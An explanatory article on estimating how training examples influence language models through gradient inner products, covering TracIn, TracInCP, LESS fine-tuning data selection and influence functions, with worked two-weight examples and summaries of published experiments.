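# Estimating the influence of training data on language models with gradient inner products, and choosing fine-tuning data by it

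## How fine-tuning changes a model, and what is asked about its data

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect what a machine-learning model does. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to statistical work on linear regression, where a single outlier can move the fitted line almost anywhere. For neural networks, calculating the exact effect usually takes too much computation, so most current methods estimate it. One group of methods compares the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters with the direction that would improve the model on a test example. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison to choose data for fine-tuning large language models. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized collection.

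### Loss, gradient and a training step

A language model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Llama-2-7B, used in many data-selection experiments, has about seven billion. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A fine-tuning example consists of an instruction, sometimes with accompanying material such as a passage to read, and an answer. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives the instruction but only the answer tokens count toward the loss.

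The loss is a number saying how badly the model predicts those tokens. Each answer token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, a quantity known as cross-entropy, and Xia and colleagues take the average:

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t \mid s, c_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the example, $s$ its instruction, $c_1$ to $c_T$ the tokens of its answer, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their contributions are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is the average, 1.04. The loss would be zero if the model gave both tokens a probability of 1.

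The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on this example changes as that parameter grows. If one pictures a space with an axis for every parameter, the current model is a point in it and the gradient is a direction: the one in which the loss on $z$ climbs fastest. Training goes the other way. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, one step is

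$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta_t \nabla\ell(z;\theta^{t})$$

where $\eta_t$, the learning rate, sets how far to go. The gradient describes the slope only at the current point, so the steps have to be small.

In practice, each step uses the average gradient of several examples, called a minibatch. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because the examples in each minibatch are drawn at random. Xia and colleagues trained with minibatches of 128 examples, a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002, and four epochs, or passes through the data. For a training set of 13,500 examples, that is a little over 400 steps.

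Most language models are trained with Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, rather than with this plain rule. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used optimizers. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each parameter thus gets its own step size, and multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step almost unchanged. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent instead, performance dropped significantly.

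### Instruction tuning, LoRA and checkpoints

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning narrows this gap. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. They held out whole clusters of related tasks to test whether the model had improved on kinds of tasks it was not tuned on. The tuned model did substantially better than the untuned one on most of these tasks. Scores on held-out tasks also tended to rise as the researchers added more clusters to the training mixture, but they noted that this experiment could not show which training cluster had contributed most to which test task. Data attribution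 methods aim to estimate such contributions for single training examples instead of clusters.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$, LoRA uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 128 leaves about one million numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained model when fine-tuning begins.

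For data attribution, the advantage is a smaller gradient, which needs entries only for the added matrices. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues trained 135 million parameters, 1.95% of the model's size. A gradient with that many entries is still large to compute and store for each of several hundred thousand examples.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Developers keep checkpoints to recover from crashes and to pick the best version of the model afterwards. LoRA makes checkpoints much smaller because only the added matrices need saving. Hu and colleagues used it to cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Checkpoints are also useful in data attribution, because the gradient of an example changes as the parameters change, and researchers can use the saved copies to compute it at several stages of the same run.

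### Comparing two gradients

The inner product of two lists of equal length is the sum of the products of the entries in matching positions. If a toy model with two parameters has gradient (3, 4) on a test example and (4, 3) on a training example, the inner product of the two gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Doubling the training example's gradient to (8, 6) doubles the inner product to 48, although the gradient's direction stays the same.

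Cosine similarity removes this dependence on length by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and it remains 0.96 when the training gradient doubles. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0, as for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), means they are at right angles, so a small step along one gradient has, to a first approximation, no effect on the loss that the other gradient was computed from. The choice between the inner product and the cosine determines whether examples with large gradients get an advantage.

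### Choosing examples under a budget

Choosing fine-tuning data starts with a candidate pool, a large collection of examples from many sources. Xia and colleagues used about 270,000 examples from four collections, two built largely from existing language-processing datasets and two made up of open-ended requests with answers written by people. They wanted a model that did well on a particular target, and had only a few examples of it, called the query set. For TyDiQA, a test of questions about passages in several languages, the query set held nine examples, one per language. It held 69 for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and 285 for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The budget, the number of examples allowed in training, was 5% of the pool.

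Training directly on the query set drastically reduced performance. Training on the whole pool is possible, but it takes a lot of compute and can hurt performance on the target task, because a general-purpose mixture may contain examples that are irrelevant or harmful to that task.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give the task a formal statement. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the pool, $\mathcal{Q}$ the query set with $M$ examples $q_1$ to $q_M$, and $B$ the budget. One looks for the subset

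$$\hat{\mathcal{S}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S}\subseteq\mathcal{D},\ |\mathcal{S}|=B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}};q_j)$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{S}}$ stands for the parameters after training on $\mathcal{S}$ alone. In words: of all subsets of the permitted size, find the one that leaves the lowest average loss on the query set. The query set is a stand-in here. The real aim is a low loss on the target task as a whole, which nobody can measure while choosing.

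The set-up has stayed fairly stable. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) again describes a 5% subset, four epochs and LoRA, now with the newer Llama-3.2-3B. But real training mixtures are much larger. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that papers on selection typically pick about 10,000 examples from 100,000 to 200,000, while models in actual use often train on hundreds of thousands to millions, drawn from still larger pools. They tested pools of up to 5.8 million examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists 2.27 million examples from 16 sources in the fine-tuning data of its smaller reasoning model.

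The selection problem cannot be solved by trying every subset, because each one would take a complete training run to test. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and the number of ways to choose 5% of 270,000 examples has more than 23,000 digits.

A more modest plan is to measure examples one at a time. Train on everything, then remove a single example, train again from the start, and see how the loss on a test example changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd define this leave-one-out influence as

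$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z_i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

A positive value means that the loss is higher without the example, so the example was helping. The method needs no assumptions about the model and is easy to understand. But computing the value for every example in a pool of $n$ requires $n+1$ training runs, or about 270,000 for the pool of Xia and colleagues.

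Even that would not be enough, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data in a different order produce somewhat different models, and the difference can easily be larger than the effect of one example among hundreds of thousands. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the uncertainty slowly, since halving it takes four times as many runs.

Retraining does work for coarser questions. *Olmo 3* started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples and trained separate models, each with up to 100,000 more examples from a single category. Adding the data on following precise instructions raised the score on one instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4, while a coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. The published comparison covers the base mixture and seven variations on it. This method is practical for a handful of categories and measures the finished model's performance, which is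 what a developer cares about, but it cannot rank the examples within a category.

Gradient methods estimate how training on a candidate example would change the loss on a test or query example, without retraining the model for each candidate. TracIn, a method from 2020, sums inner products of gradients over the course of training, and LESS adapts it to instruction tuning. Both give each candidate an influence score, and a positive score means that the loss should fall.

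### From "these gradients align" to "keep this example"

A high influence score is a good reason to keep an example only if several premises are at least roughly true, and any one of them can be false even when the others are true.

1. The inner product of two gradients predicts the effect of a small training step. The prediction treats the loss as a straight slope around the current parameters. Real steps have a finite size, and Adam does not move exactly along the gradient.

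2. Scores at a few checkpoints stand for the whole run. LESS takes its gradients from four checkpoints of a trial run on randomly chosen data, whereas the final model trains on the selected data and follows a path of its own. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, describes a method designed to counter a related weakness: initial scores correlate less and less with the actual fall in loss as training goes on.

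3. Scores for single examples add up. Xia and colleagues concede that two identical examples receive the same high score, as if the second copy would help as much as the first. The error can also run the other way. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

4. Alignment reflects what an example teaches. Xia and colleagues read their selections this way, as examples that call for the same kind of reasoning as the target task. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) disputes the reading. It cites several findings that gradients encode the surface format of a text more strongly than its content, and adds an experiment that varies task and answer format independently.

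5. Lower loss on the query set means better performance on the task. Loss measures how well the model predicts the tokens of a reference answer; a benchmark usually checks whether the model's own answer is right. Xia and colleagues list the imperfect link between the two among the limitations of their method, and Nayak and colleagues found cases in which the training subset that left the higher query loss produced the better score on the task.

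## The inner product as a prediction of one training step

Suppose a model has parameters $\theta^t$ partway through training, and the next step will use a single example $z$. The step will also change the loss on another example, $z_{\text{test}}$, which it does not use. One could take the step and measure this change, or estimate it beforehand from the gradients of the loss on the two examples.

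### Deriving the formula

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function near a point with the straight slope at that point. For the loss on the test example, it reads

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t+1}) \approx \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t}) + \nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t})\cdot(\theta^{t+1}-\theta^{t})$$

where the dot stands for the inner product. Each parameter contributes the amount by which it moves, multiplied by the rate at which the test loss responds to it. In stochastic gradient descent, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta^t)$. Substituting this, and rearranging so that a fall in the loss counts as positive, gives

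$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{t})$$

The predicted fall in test loss is the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients, so a negative inner product means a predicted rise. Because the formula is symmetric, training on the test example at the same parameters and learning rate would lower the loss on the training example by the same predicted amount.

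The error comes from curvature, which the straight slope leaves out. *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (2026), which uses gradient alignment to adjust what a model learns from unlabeled data, includes a bound on it. Write $g$ for the training gradient and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the test gradient, and let $L$ be a limit on how quickly the gradient of the test loss can change as the parameters move. Then

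$$\text{actual fall} \;\ge\; \eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g \;-\; \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Halving the learning rate halves the predicted gain and quarters the possible shortfall, so for a small enough step the predicted gain is much larger than the possible shortfall. The possible shortfall also grows with the squared length of the training gradient, so at a given learning rate the guarantee is weakest for examples with long gradients.

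### An example with two weights

For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts $w\cdot x$ and is trained with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(w\cdot x-y)^2$, whose gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. Training has reached $w=(1,0)$. On the test example $x=(1,1)$, with the correct answer $y=2$, the model predicts 1, so the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is $(-1,-1)$. Raising either weight slightly would lower the loss.

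Candidate A has $x=(2,0)$ and $y=3$, and its gradient is $(-2,0)$. The inner product with the test gradient is 2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the test loss is predicted to fall by 0.2. The step changes the weights to $(1.2,0)$, which raises the test prediction to 1.2 and lowers the test loss to 0.32, an actual fall of 0.18.

Candidate B is $x=(0,1)$, $y=-1$, with gradient $(0,1)$ and an inner product of −1. The formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.1. The step moves the weights to $(1,-0.1)$, and the loss rises by 0.105.

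| Candidate | Learning rate | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| A | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| A | 1 | −2.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.105 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | +1.50 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, a step on A brings the test prediction to exactly 2 and the loss to zero. At a learning rate of 1, the step goes in the right direction but too far, taking the prediction from 1 to 3 and leaving the loss where it began. The formula is linear in the learning rate, so the reduction it predicts keeps growing even after the real loss has started to rise. At a learning rate of 1, it predicts a fall of 2, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.5 and can't go below zero.

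An influence score depends on the training example, the test example and the model's parameters, so B is not harmful for every test example. For a test example with the same $x=(1,1)$ but the answer $y=0$, the test gradient would be $(1,1)$, and a step on B would lower the loss.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

TracIn extends the one-step prediction to a whole run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, began with an ideal score that involves no approximation. If every step uses exactly one example, then one can credit each change in the test loss to the example used at that step. The ideal influence of $z$ is the sum of the falls at the steps that used it:

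$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t})-\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t+1})\right]$$

Summed over all training examples, these scores equal the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end, $\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{0})-\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{T})$. This is a lemma in the paper. Each step uses one example, so summing over examples is the same as summing over steps, and the intermediate losses cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Garima and colleagues compare this to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between a function's values at two points from its slopes in between.

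Some of the parts can be negative. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the loss on a test example can rise at individual steps even while it generally falls. Garima and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent of the test example, and one with a negative score an opponent. Earlier work used "helpful" and "harmful". The neutral terms are clearer when the test example is mislabeled. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", its proponents push the model toward the wrong answer.

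In the two-weight model, suppose training uses A and then B, both at a learning rate of 0.1. The test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32 and then rises to 0.405. A's ideal score is 0.18 and B's is −0.085, which add up to the total fall of 0.095. If B comes first, the model ends at the same weights and the total is again 0.095, but A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.105. The ideal score therefore measures an example's exact effect in one particular run, and it depends on the order of the examples in that run.

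It is also impractical, because whoever trains the model would have to know the test example in advance and measure its loss after every step. TracIn proper replaces each measured fall with the first-order prediction:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{t})$$

One can compute this sum after training for any test example, given the saved parameters. It is no longer exact, but its error shrinks with the learning rate. Halving the rate cuts the error of a single step to about a quarter, but it then takes about twice as many steps to move the parameters the same distance, so the accumulated error falls by about half.

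The approximation also solves a second problem. The ideal score has no obvious way to divide a change in loss among the members of a minibatch. Dividing it evenly would be simple, but Hammoudeh and Lowd object that an even split hides the difference between examples that lowered the loss and examples that raised it. The first-order prediction divides without difficulty. Because a minibatch's gradient is an average, its inner product with the test gradient is one too, and each of the $b$ members receives its own term:

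$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^{t})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{t})$$

If A and B form one minibatch at a learning rate of 0.1, the test loss falls by 0.049. An even split would credit each with about 0.024. The first-order version credits A with 0.1 and B with −0.05, which add up to 0.05.

All of this assumes that the current minibatch alone determines the step. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this assumption fails for optimizers such as Adam and for momentum, the common practice of carrying part of the previous steps' direction into the next one. The Taylor expansion still applies, but it needs a different formula for the change in parameters.

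### Scoring from a few checkpoints

Even with the approximation, TracIn requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each step used. For a large model that is too much to store. Garima and colleagues therefore proposed TracInCP, which uses only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{i})$$

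Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. The derivation assumes that, between consecutive checkpoints, the learning rate is constant and training visits every example exactly once. Saving a checkpoint at the end of each epoch satisfies the second assumption. Garima and colleagues need that assumption only for an approximate version of the lemma, and they consider the score useful without it.

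Another substitution changes the scores more. The gradients should come from the step that trained on the example, but TracInCP takes them from the first checkpoint afterwards. In the two-weight model, the weights after steps on A and then B are $(1.2,-0.1)$. The scores computed there are 0.108 for A and −0.081 for B, while those computed at the steps themselves would be 0.2 and −0.08. A's score drops by almost half because A's gradient shrank as the model learned from A. The signs and the ranking are still right.

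*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining neural networks, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce the accuracy of the estimate. Garima and colleagues also see an advantage in this approach. TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint, so it ignores the order in which a particular run visited the examples, which would differ in the next run. Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that it comes closer to an example's expected influence than step-by-step TracIn does, and cite work in which it gave better results on many tasks. Which version is more accurate thus depends on the purpose, because the order matters when explaining how one finished run came out as it did but is mostly noise when judging how useful an example would be in a future run.

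Choosing fine-tuning data falls under the second purpose. Garima and colleagues note that the TracInCP sum can also represent what would have happened if training had visited an example at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, the formula applies to examples the model never trained on, which include most candidates in a pool. Xia and colleagues built LESS on this interpretation, but they point out that it is circular, because the scores are supposed to choose the training data and every checkpoint after the first epoch already depends on that data. They work around this with a trial run on random data.

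### The original experiments

Garima and colleagues tested the one-step prediction on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their network had three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters, about 30,000 times fewer than Llama-2-7B. For 100 randomly chosen test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each training step with the actual change. The correlation was 0.978, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

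This is good evidence that the loss was nearly linear over the length of one step. It is weaker evidence that the scores of individual examples are accurate, because the prediction covered each minibatch as a whole. A correlation also does not check the scale, since predictions that were always twice the actual change in loss would correlate perfectly with it.

Their other main test used self-influence, the score of a training example on its own loss. Since both gradients are then the same, the inner product is the squared length of the gradient:

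$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{i})\rVert^2$$

Self-influence is never negative. It should be high for an example with a wrong label, because the other training examples lead the model to predict a different answer, and only training on the example itself teaches it the wrong label.

The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in classes such as deer, frogs and trucks. They first trained a model on the correct labels. For 10% of the images, they then changed the label to the wrong class that this model rated most likely, which makes the errors harder to spot than random ones. A 56-layer network trained on the altered data reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. On test images it reached 87.0%, compared with 93.4% for the same network trained on clean data.

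They then ranked the training images by self-influence, using a checkpoint from every 30th epoch. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Ranking by influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example, or by representer points, which split a prediction of the network's last layer into contributions from training examples, put less than 50% of the wrong labels in the top 20%. A random ranking would have put 20% there. Correcting the wrong labels found with TracInCP also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two methods.

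Both experiments used small image classifiers, and in the CIFAR-10 test the gradients covered only the last layer. The researchers also restricted influence functions to that layer, because the calculation for the whole model would have taken too much computation. Last-layer gradients can miss a lot. For example, Hammoudeh and Lowd describe deliberate corruptions of training data that are visible only in a network's first layer.

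Another reason for caution in applying the CIFAR-10 result to data selection is that self-influence involves only one example. The test therefore shows that the length of a gradient is a good sign of a wrong label, but not whether the inner product of two different gradients identifies the training examples that help with a given test example.

Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that an example the model gets wrong tends to have a much longer gradient than the rest, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and can therefore seem influential for almost every test example. Garima and colleagues met this problem with a text classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories, so they removed misclassified training examples from the results to make the pattern clearer. For an article on Manuel Azaña, a prime minister and president of Spain, the strongest remaining proponents were articles on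 other holders of public office. The strongest opponents were articles in the category "artist", including one about a Renaissance poet who was also a politician and one about a boy-band singer who had gone into politics. These results are plausible, but Garima and colleagues present them as an illustration, not an evaluation.

The choice of checkpoint also affected which mislabeled examples ranked highly. On CIFAR-10, the researchers ranked examples using a single checkpoint and looked at the wrong labels in the top 10%. The checkpoint from epoch 30 found a larger share of mislabeled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 found more mislabeled trucks. The researchers suggest that the network learns to recognize different classes at different times. An example may therefore have a large gradient at one stage and a small one at another, so a single checkpoint will miss some mislabeled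 examples.

Late checkpoints add little because once training has converged, the loss gradients are tiny, and so are their inner products. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods in which the loss was falling quickly. Garima and colleagues also advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, because the loss fluctuates there. Weighting all checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference on CIFAR-10.

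### One-step predictions in language models

Since 2025, several groups have checked the one-step prediction on language models, usually as a side question in other work. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it for two methods of training on human preferences or rewards, using models with 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters. At each of several checkpoints, they computed the inner product between the gradient of the training objective and the gradient of the loss on a fixed set of answers. They then took one gradient step on a copy of the model and measured how much that loss fell. The squared correlation between the two was close to 1. They credit small learning rates and gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, with limiting the error. Both are standard in fine-tuning. As on MNIST, however, the comparison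 used averages over many examples, so it shows that the formula can track the effect of a whole update across training but not how well it ranks single candidates.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured the loss on single tokens while pretraining models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They compared the actual change in loss along each update with a straight-line extrapolation. After an early phase in which the loss was most sharply curved, the correlation between the two was close to 1. Fine-tuning starts from a model long past that phase, which is encouraging for the straight-line assumption. But the experiment tested only whether the loss is straight along the actual update, not whether the gradient of a training example describes that update well.

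In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested how far a step can go before the prediction fails. Using 100 factual statements and a model with four billion parameters, they changed the weights of one layer in the direction that should raise the model's score for the right word. They then compared the predicted and actual rise for steps of different lengths. A slope of 1 would mean that the two agree in size.

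| Length of step | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The prediction is slightly too optimistic in the second-to-last row and nearly useless in the last. This is the same kind of failure as candidate A's overshoot in the two-weight model. The thresholds apply only to this set-up, because the researchers fixed the length of the step. In ordinary gradient descent, the step's length depends on the length of the gradient as well as on the learning rate.

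*Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* reports a weaker result. In its one-step test on batches of grade-school mathematics problems, predicted and actual falls in loss had a correlation of 0.657, so the predictions accounted for less than half of the variation. The paper attributes the gap to the estimate being local, the noise of small batches and the use of a simplified stand-in for the real optimizer. Its method also compares gradients in only part of the network, typically the last layers, to save computation. A score that is good on average may still be unreliable for a particular batch, and a single candidate example is noisier than a batch.

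*ASCENT* (2026), a method for making fine-tuned models both safer and more useful, tested the prediction on behavior, not only on loss. For a range of changes to a model's parameters, it compared the predicted change in safety with the change in the model's responses to harmful requests, as judged by two other language models. None of these requests were used to compute the gradients. At the method's step size, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.84, and the prediction had the right sign more than 90% of the time. Agreement was better for smaller steps and worse when the step was twice as large.

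The prediction is generally accurate for one small step along the gradient, but there is less support for applying it to a full run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the first-order term dominates over one step or a short series of steps at a small learning rate, but accepts that the neglected terms can be important over the long run. *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* limits its guarantee to a single step, and lists optimizer state and interactions between steps among the factors that can change a run's outcome.

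Even an accurate prediction applies only to the examples whose gradients were used to compute it. Mircea and colleagues found that, as pretraining goes on, the gradients of different tokens increasingly oppose each other, until a step that lowers the loss on some tokens raises it on others by almost as much. So a candidate can be a proponent of one query example and an opponent of another, and averaging over the query set hides this.

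Unwanted alignment can also occur between the gradients of contradictory statements. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients of 410 factual statements with those of their negations, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", each completed with the same word. If a model treated the two as opposites, their gradients should point in opposite directions. In the four-billion-parameter model, their average cosine similarity was 0.85, and it was almost the same in a model with 30 billion parameters. A small training step that makes the true statement more likely will therefore usually do the same for the false one. The inner product predicts this side effect correctly, but a query set that contains only the true statements would not reveal it.

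## How one-step influence differs from removing an example and retraining

The inner product predicts the effect of one more small training step on an example. Someone who wants to know where a model's behavior came from usually wants to know how the model would behave if the example had never been in the training set. People use the word "influence" for both of these effects and for two others in between. TracIn adds up an example's contributions over the training run that actually took place. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, give an example slightly more weight in the training loss and estimate where the parameters would settle if training continued to the new minimum. Measuring the effect of removing the example, called leave-one-out influence, requires retraining from the start without it.

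One-step influence and leave-one-out influence can disagree even when both are exact. Suppose the two-weight model starts at $(1,0)$ and trains on A and B until it fits both perfectly, at $(1.5,-1)$. The test loss there is 1.125. Without A, nothing would move the first weight, and the test loss would end at 2. Without B, it would end at 0.125. The leave-one-out influence is therefore 0.875 for A and −1 for B, so B has the larger effect. But the inner products at the start of training were 2 for A and −1 for B, which suggests that A's effect is twice as large as B's.

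### Dividing by the curvature

Suppose training has reached parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\theta_\epsilon)=0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, differentiate this condition at $\epsilon=0$ to find how the parameters respond:

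$$\left.\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the test gradient gives the rate at which the test loss falls as $z$ gains weight:

$$\text{IF}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

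Removing $z$ lowers its weight by $1/n$, so dividing this score by $n$ gives an estimate of the leave-one-out influence.

Replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix turns the expression into the plain inner product. The inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component in each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Retraining without an example moves the parameters only slightly in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small move away from the minimum greatly increases the loss on the other training examples. A gradient of the same size moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A single gradient step doesn't depend on this curvature, because it ends before training on the other examples can undo any of the movement.

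If the training set is {A, B}, the Hessian is $\text{diag}(2, 0.5)$ and its inverse is $\text{diag}(0.5, 2)$. At $w=(1,0)$, applying the inverse changes A's score from 2 to 1 and B's from −1 to −2, so B now has the larger score in magnitude. This illustrates only how the inverse Hessian reweights directions. It is not a proper influence-function estimate, because $(1,0)$ is not a minimum of the training loss. At the actual minimum, $(1.5,-1)$, both training gradients are zero and so are both scores, although removing either example would change the test loss considerably. Slightly upweighting or downweighting an example that the model already fits perfectly has no effect, but if A is removed, nothing in training moves the first weight away from 1.

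The Hessian may also have no inverse. If B were the only training example, the Hessian would be $\text{diag}(0,1)$. The loss would be flat along the first weight, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by that zero curvature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that neural networks generally have such flat directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. This penalizes moving away from the trained parameters.

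Damping also moves the scores back toward the plain inner product. In the two-weight example, the damped scores are $2/(2+\lambda)$ for A and $-1/(0.5+\lambda)$ for B. They are equally strong at $\lambda=1$, and above that A is stronger again. Changing the damping can therefore change how influence functions rank the same examples. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

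Nobody computes the full Hessian for large models, because even for the 135 million LoRA parameters in the LESS experiments it would have about 18 quadrillion entries. The most common substitute in recent work on language models is EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Kreer and colleagues note that this simplification introduces errors that more data cannot remove.

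### Behavior, intervention and training process

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that influence methods often disagree because they estimate different quantities, not only because their approximations are inaccurate. In their framework, a question about influence must specify the behavior to measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that leads from the intervention to a new model.

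| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product | Query loss | Extra weight on the example | One step |
| TracIn | Query loss | Extra weight on the example | Sum over the run |
| Influence function | Query loss | Infinitesimal extra weight | Re-optimization near the current parameters |
| Leave-one-out | Any behavior | Removal | Retraining |

When two methods produce different rankings, both may be right unless they share all three parts, in which case at least one is inaccurate.

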